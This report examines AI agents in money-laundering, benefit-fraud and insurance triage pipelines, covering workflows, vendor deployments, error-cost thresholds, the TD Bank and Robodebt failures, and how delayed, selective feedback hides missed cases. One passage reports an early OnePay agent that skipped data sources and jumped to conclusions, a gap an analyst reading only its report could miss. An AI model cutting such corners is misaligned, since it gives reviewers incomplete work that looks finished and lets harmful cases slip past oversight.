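# AI in risk triage and compliance pipelines: the cost of errors, delayed feedback and human oversight

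## How triage pipelines work and why AI is entering them

A triage pipeline flags cases, reviews them briefly, and either closes them or passes them on for investigation or action. Banks use these pipelines to check payments for money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as lawful income. Public agencies use them to find fraud in benefit claims, and health insurers use them to find bills and treatment requests they should not pay for. An alert is a case that a rule or statistical model has flagged for review. Closing an alert means ending its review with no action, while escalating it means sending it to a fuller review. A missed case is one that a reviewer closed although it deserved action, and a false alarm is one that the pipeline flagged or acted on although nothing was wrong.

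People have done most of this reviewing by hand. Banks are now giving parts of it to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that gather evidence with software tools and make or propose decisions over several steps. The work is an obvious candidate for automation because it is repetitive, expensive and well documented. Automating it is also dangerous, because a single error can cost a great deal and most errors are discovered late, indirectly or never.

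### One money-laundering alert, from rule to examiner

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers split their cash into smaller sums to avoid the report, an offence called structuring. A rule that flags only days above $10,000 would miss a customer who pays in $3,000 in cash ten times within fifteen days, so banks also run rules that add up smaller deposits over a longer period. This pattern comes from *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the US bank examiners' manual from the FFIEC, the regulators' joint council (the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on such reporting). The bank's management chooses the thresholds and should be able to explain them in writing. Changes generally need approval from the compliance officer or senior management.

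When the rule triggers an alert, an analyst first checks only whether the deposits have an obvious innocent explanation, such as a restaurant banking its takings. *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, a guide from the anti-money-laundering (AML) software vendor Sanction Scanner, gives a rule of thumb of five to ten minutes for this first review. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports, gave no official estimate in its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) because it lacked the data. The analyst then either closes the alert and records the reason or escalates it.

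An escalated alert becomes a case. The same vendor estimates that a senior analyst spends two to eight hours reviewing the transaction history, the customer's profile and the other parties to the payments. The analyst must judge the customer's intent. FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators stated in joint answers to banks' questions that transactions near the $10,000 threshold do not by themselves oblige a bank to report. The duty arises when the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer arranged the transactions to avoid the cash report. The bank does not have to prove a crime, which is law enforcement's job. The analyst writes up the findings and recommends for or against filing a suspicious activity report, the confidential report that a financial firm sends to the authorities when it suspects crime.

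A designated officer or a committee decides whether to file a report. FinCEN estimated in 2020 that this step takes 20 minutes per case on average, and adopted a banking survey's figure that 42% of cases end in a report. For the rest, it allowed 25 minutes to document the reasons for not filing. Under the manual, banks are still asked to document these decisions, but according to the October 2025 answers, which supersede it on this point, they have no duty to do so, and a short statement is usually enough if they do. A bank that later wants to compare an AI with its analysts' past closures may therefore find only one sentence per case.

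If the officer decides to file, the bank has 30 days from when a review gives it reason to suspect something, or 60 when it cannot identify a suspect. An alert alone does not start this period, so alerts can sit in a queue with no fixed deadline, although the FFIEC expects banks to finish reviews within a "reasonable period of time". The report is usually short, and in 2019 about 83% had a narrative of a page or less. The bank keeps the report and its supporting documents for five years, and is not allowed to tell the customer that the report exists.

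Next, a supervisor checks all or a sample of the filed reports against the evidence behind them, and an independent party validates the monitoring rules. Under FFIEC procedures, government examiners later follow one alert through the entire process and sample the bank's decisions, including decisions not to file. They also pick customer accounts, read two or three months of statements, and check whether the monitoring system caught any activity they find unusual. This is one of the few steps in which anyone looks for activity that never raised an alert. Examiners judge the bank's process more than its individual decisions. If the bank followed its procedures, they should not criticize it for one unfiled report unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

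Traditional rule-based monitoring often has a false-alarm rate above 95%, according to *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025), a review of the research. If this means that first review closes 95% of alerts, a thousand alerts yield about 50 cases, and at FinCEN's 42%, about 21 of those lead to reports. Based on Sanction Scanner's times, the first reviews and investigations would take roughly 180 to 570 hours.

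A separate estimate falls within that range. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks, surveyed 15 of its members and divided the yearly hours of everyone who works on alerts, investigations, drafting and quality checks by the number of reports filed. It got 21.41 hours per report, or about 450 hours for the batch of a thousand. FinCEN's figure was 1.98 hours per report. Much of the gap probably arises because FinCEN's 2020 method left out first review and case assembly. The institute was also arguing for a higher official number, and it surveyed only banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Still, both figures are consistent with a pipeline in which most of the labour goes into alerts that never lead to a report.

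### Benefit flags and treatment approvals

A benefits agency typically starts with a data match, comparing what a claimant declared with wage records, tax files or another agency's register. A mismatch or a high score from a statistical model raises a flag. A caseworker reads the file and may write to the claimant for payslips or an explanation, which takes weeks. The caseworker then closes the flag or finds an overpayment. That finding can reduce or stop the benefit, leave the claimant with a debt and add a penalty, and the agency may refer suspected deliberate fraud to a prosecutor. The file holds the data match, the letters and the decision notice, and the claimant can normally appeal.

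Health insurers review some treatments before they happen and some bills afterwards. Software checks them against coverage rules and approves the clear cases. In the United States, a nurse usually compares the remaining requests with written clinical criteria and can approve them, but sends possible refusals on medical grounds to a physician. An urgent request may need an answer within days or sooner, while a dispute over a bill can last for months. The insurer records the criteria it applied and the reason for any refusal, which the patient or doctor can appeal.

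All three pipelines make both kinds of error, but the typical serious error differs. At the bank, it is a miss. An analyst closes the alert on the ten deposits, the money moves on, and nobody complains because only the launderer knows the decision was wrong. Misses are probably the norm. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* cites an Interpol figure that the financial industry detects about 2% of global financial crime flows. In the other two pipelines, the serious error is often a wrongful action against a person, who loses an income or goes without treatment. That person knows something has happened and has a reason to object, though not always the means.

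This difference affects what to automate. At a bank, the main danger is wrongly closing an alert, so an AI that may only close alerts still carries that danger. At a benefits agency, the same permission mostly leaves claimants alone, and at an insurer, where closing means approving, it mostly gets people treated sooner. But banks also close the accounts of innocent customers, and public agencies also lose money to fraudulent claims that their caseworkers approve.

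### Why the work attracts AI

US financial firms filed more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, a record and about 8% more than the year before, according to FinCEN counts in Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million of them. Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, notes that the average community bank files less than one report a week while the largest institutions file more than 500 a day, so a few very large banks have the most to gain from automation.

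This labour is expensive. McKinsey reports that banks commonly assign 10 to 15% of their staff to identifying customers and controlling money laundering. In WorkFusion's *2025 Financial Crime Benchmarking Survey and Report* (2026), 94% of banks named heavy manual workloads as their key operating challenge in this area, though WorkFusion sells automation and so has an interest in that finding. The FFIEC tells examiners that banks should not tailor the volume of alerts solely to existing staffing levels, so when alerts multiply, a bank hires, lets a backlog grow, or automates.

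Older software could do little with the evidence because so much of it is text, such as news articles about a customer, descriptions of a business, notes from an earlier review and company documents. Medical records and claimants' letters pose the same problem in the other two pipelines. Language models can read this material and write the summary a reviewer needs. They can also follow written procedures, which regulated firms have plenty of. Investigators already document their conclusions for supervisors and examiners, so an agent that logs its searches and reasons fits into existing oversight.

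Supervisors are drawn to AI for the same reasons. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) describes the UK Financial Conduct Authority's plans to use generative AI to triage information from the firms it oversees.

But cheaper review may not mean better reports. Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering work at Wells Fargo, told Butler that banks are penalised for late or missing reports but don't get into trouble for filing too many. He expects agents to guarantee more reports, though not necessarily better ones. If he is right, some of the work that banks save will shift to the police and prosecutors who have to read the reports.

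### Scoring models, assistants and agents

People in the industry call all of the following "AI", but the differences between them matter to anyone deciding what a system may do alone.

Banks have for years used scoring models, which take structured data about a transaction or customer and return a number that the bank uses to raise, rank or suppress alerts. These models don't read documents or write reasons for their scores. Nie and colleagues describe a modest example in which researchers used clustering and optimisation to adjust the thresholds of existing rules. This cut alerts by 5.4% without losing suspicious activity that the old thresholds had caught.

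When an investigator asks, a language-model assistant summarises a file, extracts facts from documents or drafts the narrative of a report, and the investigator decides what to do with the text. KPMG's *Mind the gaps*, based on interviews with 20 compliance leaders at US banks in 2026, reports that such tools already fill in 50 to 70% of the text of suspicious activity narratives and cut case preparation from 45 minutes to seconds. McKinsey puts the overall productivity gain from assistants at 15 to 20%. These findings are compatible because preparation is only one part of an investigation that may last hours.

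An agent works through the case by itself. It chooses and fetches the records it needs, compares them with the bank's policies and reaches a disposition, the term for the outcome of an alert. McKinsey claims gains of 200 to 2,000% from such agents, reasoning that one person can supervise 20 or more of them. This is the consultancy's account of its own experience, and much of the gain depends on people no longer reading most cases.

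Agents can have different amounts of authority. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve each decision. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, a person watches and can intervene. In other arrangements, the agent closes alerts and nobody reviews them unless a later check selects them. KPMG's interviewees regard a human decision on each case as a regulatory necessity, and one said that a computer cannot be the last actor in the log of a reporting decision. But according to the same article, agents eliminate 80 to 90% of false alarms in sanctions screening, the matching of customers' names against lists of sanctioned persons. A person may still confirm each of those closures. If not, the rule that humans decide covers only the cases that reach the last step, which excludes any alert the agent wrongly closed.

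Adoption figures also depend on what counts as AI. Chartis Research found that over 20% of banks had AI in full operation for money-laundering monitoring and about one in three for fraud prevention, but the most common types were traditional machine learning and language processing.

### Three deployments

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), with assets of $34.6 billion, uses two agents from the software company Nasdaq Verafin. One reviews sanctions alerts, and the other handles enhanced due diligence, the deeper background review that banks give to high-risk customers. The bank's compliance officer, David Dawson, said it bought the agents because investigators had been collecting information by hand from many systems and so began their analysis from different starting points. Now the agents collect the information, and investigators spend more of their time on analysis. Nasdaq Verafin's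 *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* reports that both kinds of work take 50% less time. FNBO also told Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, that agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts.

The bank uses a separate assistant from another vendor for fraud cases. Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation* reports that it saves 11 to 13 minutes per case, or 35 to 40%, which implies that a case used to take about half an hour. If the same staff spent all the saved time on new cases, they could handle at least 54% more. Pindrop reports a 42% rise in cases handled, so some of the saved time evidently went to other things.

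These figures come from vendors and their customers, and those for the sanctions agent vary widely. In June 2026, Nasdaq Verafin (2026) advertised a cut in review workload of "up to" 90%, based on initial customer results. More than 650 institutions had adopted its agents by then. On the same day, its head of commercial strategy wrote in *From Automation to Intelligence* (Taylor, 2026) that the cut was more than 75% "for some teams". FNBO, the showcase customer, got a 50% cut. A bank planning its staffing should start from the lowest of these figures.

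The time savings don't show whether decisions are accurate. A bank that closed every alert unread would save all of its review time and, in the batch of a thousand above, match the analysts' outcomes in 979 cases, but it would get the only 21 that mattered wrong. Nasdaq Verafin doesn't report how many cases FNBO missed before or after it began using the tool. Pindrop advertises a 50% "lift in decision accuracy", but credits it to signals from another of its products. Faster research might well improve decisions by giving investigators more time to think, but it might also lead them to read a tidy summary and look no further.

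OnePay, a US consumer finance company, built its own agent for money-laundering investigations. An alert starts the agent automatically. The agent loads the company's procedures, gathers the customer's profile and transactions, and analyses only that data. It then searches the open web and writes a report recommending how to resolve the case. A human analyst makes the final decision on every case, and a log records which data the agent pulled and how it reasoned.

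The engineers imposed the fixed order because an early version of the agent, given looser instructions, skipped data sources or jumped to conclusions. An analyst who sees only the finished report could easily miss that the agent never opened a source. OnePay also found that when the agent misapplied a policy, the policy was almost always ambiguous, so the company rewrote it to help the human analysts too. OnePay describes the improvement in investigation quality as "night-and-day" but has not published a measured gain.

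The third is the Financial Crimes AI Agent that FIS, a supplier of banking software, is developing with the AI company Anthropic. According to A-Team Insight's *FIS and Anthropic Target AML Investigations with Agentic AI*, the agent assembles evidence from a bank's systems, compares the activity with known patterns of laundering and passes the higher-risk cases to investigators, who still review them. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were among the first to work with it, and FIS planned a wider release for the second half of 2026. Each bank decides how carefully to review the lowest-ranked cases, where a missed case would most likely be.

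Vendors are already moving past this division of labour. Nasdaq Verafin planned an option for the third quarter of 2026 that lets agents handle false alarms from start to closure, with each bank setting how much human review it wants. It also announced an agent for money-laundering alerts that would begin with cash structuring, the kind of alert the ten $3,000 deposits set off. Taylor writes that banks usually start by approving every recommendation, and that many later find automatic decisions on lower-risk alerts no different from tuning a traditional monitoring system.

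The comparison is partly right, because thresholds have always dismissed millions of transactions that no person saw. But a compliance officer can read a threshold, know exactly which deposits it lets through, and rerun it on last year's data to get the same answer. An agent judges each file anew, so the bank can learn what it lets through only by reviewing the closed alerts again.

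## What each kind of error costs

Rereading every closed alert would use up the hours an agent saves, so a bank has to decide which alerts a person should review. That choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the bank bears only part of that harm.

### Who pays for misses, false alarms and delays

A missed case costs a bank money mainly if the authorities find out. In 2024, FinCEN could fine a bank up to $69,733 for each report it wilfully failed to file, or the value of the transaction up to $278,937 if that was higher, according to its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank. "Wilfully" includes reckless disregard, so the government doesn't have to show that the bank meant to break the law. But an isolated, honest miss usually costs the bank nothing, since examiners should not criticise it for a single unfiled report.

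A missed case can still cost people outside the institution a great deal. From 2018 to 2023, TD processed more than 3,000 transactions, worth over $300 million, for a Ponzi scheme posing as a property company. It began reporting the scheme only after a law-enforcement inquiry in 2021, and those reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. The investors who lost money had no say in how carefully TD checked the transactions. At a benefits agency, taxpayers bear the cost of a missed case. At a health insurer, the company pays first, and its other customers may pay later through their premiums.

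A false alarm does little harm if it only takes up a reviewer's time, but much more if it leads to a closed account, a false debt or a refused treatment. The person affected bears most of that harm, and the organisation shares it only if somebody makes it pay. A bank that counts only its own expenses will therefore underestimate the harm false alarms do.

False alarms are also numerous where wrongdoing is rare. Australia's inquiry into the Robodebt benefits scheme heard evidence that welfare fraud was tiny, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. If 1% of 100,000 claimants were cheating and a check were right 95% of the time for both cheats and honest claimants, it would correctly flag 950 people and wrongly flag 4,950.

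Delay can do harm even when the final decision is right. From 2018 to 2021, TD customers received more than $5 billion into accounts that the bank's staff had already asked to close, an average of over $250,000 per account. In one case, investigators asked in October 2018 to close the accounts of a brokerage firm with over $200 million in suspicious foreign activity, and the bank closed them in July 2019. A few weeks' wait can leave a claimant behind on rent or make a patient's illness worse. An organisation can estimate the cost of delay by multiplying a daily cost by the expected wait, but the daily cost differs greatly between cases.

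### When closing a case without review pays

Consider an alert that an agent proposes to close. If no person reviews it, the expected cost is the probability that the alert deserved action multiplied by the cost of a miss. If a person does review it, the bank pays for the review and, assuming for now that reviewers are never wrong, avoids the miss. So the bank should close the alert without review only if:

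probability it deserves action × cost of a miss < cost of review

The highest probability the bank should accept is the cost of review divided by the cost of a miss.

A hypothetical bank has 100,000 alerts a year, of which 2,000 deserve a report. A review costs $50 and a miss costs $20,000, so closing an alert without review saves money only if the chance that it deserves a report is below 0.25%. The average chance is 2%, eight times that threshold, so closing alerts at random would lose money. The agent is useful only if it can pick out alerts that are much less likely than average to deserve a report.

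Suppose the agent closes 80,000 alerts alone and 100 of them should have been reported. The bank saves $4 million in reviews and loses $2 million through misses, a gain of $2 million before paying for the agent. At 200 misses, the gain is gone. At 300, the misses cost $6 million, which is $2 million more than the bank saved. The agent is right about 99.875% of the alerts it closes with 100 misses and 99.625% with 300, so a vendor could truthfully claim "over 99% accuracy" in both cases.

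The bank also has to apply the threshold to separate groups of alerts, because one group can be too risky to close even when the average risk is acceptable. Suppose 70,000 of the closed alerts contain 20 misses and the other 10,000, perhaps from a newer payment product, contain 80. The risk in the larger group is about 0.03%, and closing those alerts saves the bank a net $3.1 million. In the smaller group the risk is 0.8%, and closing those alerts saves $500,000 in reviews but costs $1.6 million in misses. The bank should send those 10,000 back to people for review.

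Both prices may be wrong. Fifty dollars pays for half an hour of an analyst's time at $100 an hour, including overheads, which is reasonable if some of the alerts would have gone on to a long investigation. But Sanction Scanner's rule of thumb for the first review alone was five to ten minutes. If the agent saves only $15 per alert, the threshold falls to 0.075%, and the agent with 100 misses saves $1.2 million while its misses still cost $2 million.

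The cost of a miss is harder to estimate. A bank that considered only fines could reach $20,000 by assuming a 29% chance of a $69,733 penalty, or a 7% chance of the $278,937 maximum. For most single misses the real chance is probably far lower, so a figure of $20,000 already includes some allowance for harm to others or for the chance that the miss is part of a larger failure. A bank should state which of these it has included. It should also rerun the calculation with figures such as $5,000 and $100,000, which would move the threshold to 1% and 0.05% respectively.

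Staff shortages also complicate the cost of review. In 2018 TD had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and its staff handled fewer than 60% of alerts within the target time. With such a backlog, reviewing one alert delays another. At the example's prices, reviewing an alert with a 0.1% chance of deserving a report avoids $20 of expected loss, while reviewing one with a 2% chance avoids $400. It makes sense to review the riskier alerts first, and even to drop some low-risk ones. But a bank could use the same reasoning to excuse having too few analysts. FinCEN criticised TD for much the same thing, after TD's global head of anti-money-laundering work responded to the backlog partly by looking for ways to reduce "investigative rigor". The cost of review should therefore be based on what a properly staffed team would cost.

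### Comparing the agent with the people it replaces

Human reviewers also miss things, so a fair comparison sets an AI system's errors against those of the people who do the work now. TD hired contractors to help clear its backlog, and FinCEN quotes employees who called the contractors' work "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent".

If reviewers catch only some of the deserving cases they see, a review prevents only that share of the expected loss. The threshold is then the cost of review divided by the product of the cost of a miss and the share caught. If reviewers catch 70%, the threshold rises from 0.25% to about 0.36%. The table gives the bank's yearly result under both assumptions.

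| Deserving cases the agent closes | Share of the 80,000 | Result if people would catch all of them | Result if people would catch 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125% | gain of $2 million | gain of $2.6 million |
| 200 | 0.25% | break-even | gain of $1.2 million |
| 300 | 0.375% | loss of $2 million | loss of $0.2 million |

Human reviewers also miss cases, so the agent's 100 misses raise the bank's total by 70 rather than 100. If people who catch 70% of deserving cases reviewed all 100,000 alerts, they would miss 600 of the 2,000 deserving cases. With the agent, people review only the 20,000 alerts it doesn't close, and they miss 570 of the 1,900 deserving cases there. Adding the agent's 100 misses brings the total to 670. Comparing only the agent's 100 misses with the original 600 would make the agent look six times better than people, because it leaves out the 570 cases that people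 still miss.

It could do better if the lighter workload made people more careful. They would have to catch about 74% of the deserving cases they still see, instead of 70%, to bring the total back to 600. That seems achievable, but the bank would have to measure it. People may also catch fewer than 70% of the cases that fool the agent, since a well-disguised transaction can fool a person too. Human review of those alerts would then be worth less, and the agent's closures would do less extra harm.

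### One fault, many cases

So far we have assumed a steady 100 misses a year. If the misses were independent of each other, the yearly number would almost always fall between 70 and 130, and the bank could budget for it.

An agent's mistakes are often correlated. Every copy runs on the same model with the same instructions, so if it accepts a certain kind of false invoice once, it will probably accept the next one too. Human analysts trained on the same manual also share blind spots, but twenty analysts seldom misread a document in exactly the same way, and one may mention a doubt to a colleague.

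Suppose the agent misses 50 cases in 19 years out of 20, and in the remaining year misreads a common type of alert and misses 1,050. The bank still averages 100 misses and a $2 million gain a year, but in the bad year it saves $4 million and loses $21 million.

Each miss is also likely to cost more in that year. FinCEN's order lists the "systemic nature" of violations among the factors it weighs in setting a penalty, including their number, the failure rate and how long they lasted. FinCEN could also fine a bank up to $69,733 for each day of a wilfully inadequate programme, however many cases the bank missed that day. If a miss in the bad year costs $60,000 instead of $20,000, that year's net loss is $59 million, and the agent loses about $100,000 a year on average even though its average accuracy is unchanged.

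Criminals can make a repeated fault worse by looking for it. TD's investigators knew that launderers were targeting the bank partly because its policies differed from other banks'. A gap that lets through 50 cases in its first year may let through far more once criminals learn to use it. The damage depends on how soon the bank notices the gap, which may take years.

### TD Bank: what the monitoring never covered

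On 10 October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to file inaccurate cash reports and to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme. Its US parent company pleaded guilty to related charges. The bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024, according to the Justice Department's announcement, which the IRS published as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. FinCEN found that the bank had wilfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions totalling about $1.5 billion.

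TD used conventional rule-based software, not an AI agent, and the rules didn't cover most transactions. The software lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of domestic payments on the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries many US wages and bills. Employees proposed a rule for these payments in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. Some later internal assessments wrongly recorded ACH payments as covered, when the software checked only international ones. A few decisions about what to monitor, rather than misjudgments of individual payments, left these domestic payments unmonitored for years.

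TD made a similar mistake with Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals. From 2020 it monitored Zelle payments with rules designed for wire transfers. One rule raised an alert only when an account received at least $10,000 in two or more transfers within five business days. But Zelle limited payments to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the rule only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these rules. From 2017 to 2023, its customers made about 300 million Zelle transactions. In 2021 an analyst investigated possible human trafficking that an employee had reported manually. The analyst found that many of the accounts had used Zelle and similar services and that no automated alert had flagged the activity.

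Even an AI agent that reviewed every TD alert correctly would have missed these payments, because they never generated alerts. A bank that calculates its error costs only from alerts, as in the invented example, leaves out this kind of miss.

TD's penalties totaled $3.1 billion, according to Fortune (2024). That is roughly two dollars for every dollar of suspicious transactions FinCEN counted. The bank agreed to pay $1.89 billion to the Justice Department, $1.3 billion to FinCEN, $450 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and $123.5 million to the Federal Reserve. These amounts add up to about $3.76 billion, but the combined total is lower because the agencies credited some payments against each other, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024).

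That ratio is a poor guide to what an ordinary software fault would cost. TD's managers knew about many of the gaps and left them open to save money, while the bank spent about a tenth as much as its peers on this work. A bank that finds and promptly fixes a fault in its agent is in a much better position. The risk grows when employees report a fault and managers decide not to fix it.

Besides paying fines, TD accepted outside monitors, with a three-year term for the Justice Department and a four-year term for FinCEN. It nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, and it has to pay consultants to re-examine activity going back to 2018. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reported that the bank was still working on remediation in December 2026.

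### Robodebt: one wrong calculation, 433,000 people

Robodebt, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income the person had declared each fortnight. If the figures differed, the government asked the person to explain why and raised a debt against anyone who didn't.

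The method fails for people whose income is uneven. A person might earn A$13,000 in six months of work, then claim benefits for six months with no income. Averaged over the year, her income appears to be A$500 every fortnight, including the fortnights for which she truthfully declared no income. The calculation, which is simple division and requires no AI, produces the same false discrepancy for every seasonal worker, student and casual employee with a similar year.

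Basing a debt on averaging alone was also unlawful. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It kept using the method despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions against it.

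The scheme lost money even by the government's own accounting. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, estimated that the scheme cost A$971 million to run, suspend and unwind, and saved A$406 million. The prime minister read out these figures on the day the inquiry's report appeared, according to Shorten's transcript, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The net cost was therefore A$565 million, not counting the wider harm to society. The settlement of June 2026 adds as much as A$548.5 million, which would bring the net cost to about A$1.1 billion.

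The gaps in TD's monitoring let suspicious payments pass unreviewed, whereas Robodebt took action against people, many of whom owed nothing. In both, the original decision took little effort to make or to apply to one more case, but the harm from the error grew with every case.

### Harm without an agreed price

The threshold also applies to actions against people. An agency should act without a human check only if the probability that the action is wrong, multiplied by the resulting harm, is less than the cost of the check. This is difficult to apply because the harm is hard to quantify.

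The Robodebt settlements show how much such a number can change. The 2021 settlement paid about A$112 million, which Shorten described as interest on the money taken. Shared equally among the 381,000 people who had paid, that would be about A$294 each. The 2026 settlement sets aside another A$475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes the average A$3,800 each before the litigation funder takes its share. The events were the same, but the Royal Commission had published documents supporting the allegation that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care. As with TD, the price of the error depended partly on what the people in charge had known.

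Amounts also differ within the 2026 settlement. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. Most of those who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. People who choose an individual assessment can receive up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm linked to a financial or physical loss, and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. If a caseworker's check costs A$50 and the harm from a wrong debt is valued at A$1,750, skipping the check is justified when fewer than 2.9% of debts are wrong. If the harm is valued at A$50,000, the limit falls to 0.1%. An agency could therefore defend very different levels of automation depending on which value it chooses.

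Some of the harm cannot be measured in money. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt demands, and the 2026 settlement covers people who became mentally ill after a death to which a debt had contributed. Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering the scheme caused. He approved the sums as a fair compromise between the parties, and an agency should not treat them as the cost of future errors.

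An agency that can't agree on the cost of a wrongful debt can still work out what cost its choices imply. If it skips a A$50 check on decisions that are wrong 2% of the time, it is treating a wrongful debt as costing less than A$2,500. Officials, claimants' advocates and auditors can debate whether that figure is acceptable far more easily than they can debate an accuracy rate, but they need to see the assumptions behind it. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies document the data and assumptions behind the savings they expect from such programmes, and give them to the finance department to test.

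## How late and how partial the feedback is

These estimates all need a count of errors, which the organisation running the pipeline rarely has. A bank knows how many alerts its agent closed, and perhaps how often its analysts agreed with the agent, but it rarely finds out later that a closed alert involved a crime. The feedback it does get tends to be late, to cover only some cases, to rest on opinion, or to reflect the bank's own action as much as the customer's conduct.

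### Four defects

Feedback delay is the time between a decision and reliable evidence of whether it was right. It is long at banks because the evidence comes from outside, for example from a police inquiry or a victim's complaint. For the Ponzi scheme at TD, the delay was about three years. By the time the evidence arrives, the system may have changed. If a bank updates its agent every three months and learns of errors 18 months after they happen, the version that made them is six updates old.

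When feedback is late but has no other defect, waiting solves the problem. Card fraud comes fairly close to this, because cardholders read their statements and dispute payments they didn't make. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, 2018) models how the labels arrive. Investigators check a small number of alerts each day, and those transactions get a label almost at once. The rest get one only when a customer disputes the payment, or when enough time has passed without a dispute for the company to count it as genuine. Training one model on the investigators' recent verdicts and another on the older labels, then combining their scores, worked better than training a single model on all the labels. The recent verdicts were the most useful for ranking new alerts, but there were too few of them to have much influence on the single model.

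Selective feedback arrives only for some decisions, typically the escalated ones. When an analyst investigates an alert and finds a restaurant depositing its takings, the bank learns that the alert was false. If an agent closes the alert instead, nobody looks further and the bank never learns whether closing it was a mistake. The bank can therefore measure its false alarms fairly well but can hardly measure its misses. Tests of learning systems can easily leave this problem out. Viswambaran (2026), in *Adaptive Workflow Intelligence*, simulated a business workflow with delayed outcomes and found that adaptive systems recovered from a sudden change faster than fixed automation. However, every action in the simulation eventually produced an outcome, whereas closing an alert does not.

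A proxy label stands in for a truth that nobody knows. In triage it is usually an analyst's verdict, so "98% accurate" may only mean that the agent agreed with analysts 98% of the time. The hypothetical bank has 2,000 deserving cases among its 100,000 alerts. If its analysts catch 70% of those cases, they find 1,400 and miss 600. An agent that copied the analysts exactly would miss the same 600 and still score 100%. An agent that escalated all 2,000 cases and nothing else would score lower, because the 600 that the analysts missed would count as false alarms.

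*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that an extra input can make a model worse at predicting the truth if the model learns from a proxy. Suppose the analysts at one office escalate alerts more readily than those at others. A model that is trained on the analysts' decisions and has the office as an input will learn their habits as if they were facts about the customers. The bank can't tell from its records alone whether a difference between two offices comes from the analysts or the customers. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the same point about diagnoses, and concludes that checking for such bias nearly always requires experts in the field.

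Acting on a case changes what anyone can observe afterwards, so the outcome reflects both the nature of the case and the effect of the decision. This mixing of causes is called confounding. If a bank closes an account, the suspicious payments through it stop, whether or not the customer was laundering money. If an insurer refuses a treatment and the patient gets worse, nobody can see whether the treatment would have helped. Robodebt had an especially misleading version of this problem. The government raised debts against people who didn't answer its letters, and counting each of those debts as a confirmed overpayment would have made the method look very accurate.

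### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have studied selective feedback since at least 1992. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) describes a learner that receives apples one at a time and must taste or discard each. Tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. In a triage pipeline, tasting corresponds to escalating a case, and a good apple is a case that deserves action.

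An example from Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, shows how partial feedback limits learning. In triage terms, invoices come in an unlimited number of kinds, and exactly one kind hides laundering. If the agent were always told the truth afterwards, it could close everything until its first miss and escalate that kind from then on, making one mistake in total. With apple-tasting feedback, it learns the truth only about the invoices it escalates, so it never hears about its misses. It can find the bad kind only by escalating invoices that are probably innocent, and Raman and colleagues prove that its expected number of mistakes must then grow with the number of cases.

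In the reverse case, every kind of invoice deserves escalation except one. The agent escalates everything, raises one false alarm, learns the exception and makes no further mistakes, so apple-tasting feedback does it no harm. An agent gets the evidence it needs to correct itself when it escalates too much, but not when it closes too much.

Helmbold and his co-authors also put a number on the damage. Take a learner that, with full feedback, would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses. They showed how to convert it into one that works with apple-tasting feedback over T cases and whose expected number of mistakes is at most:

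M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The square root comes from a trade-off between unnecessary escalations and misses. The converted learner escalates a small random fraction p of the cases it would otherwise close, which causes up to p × T unnecessary escalations. It can detect a miss only when it escalates the case, which happens once in every 1/p misses on average, so it makes about M₋/p mistakes while learning from M₋ misses. The sum of these two amounts is smallest when p is √(M₋/T).

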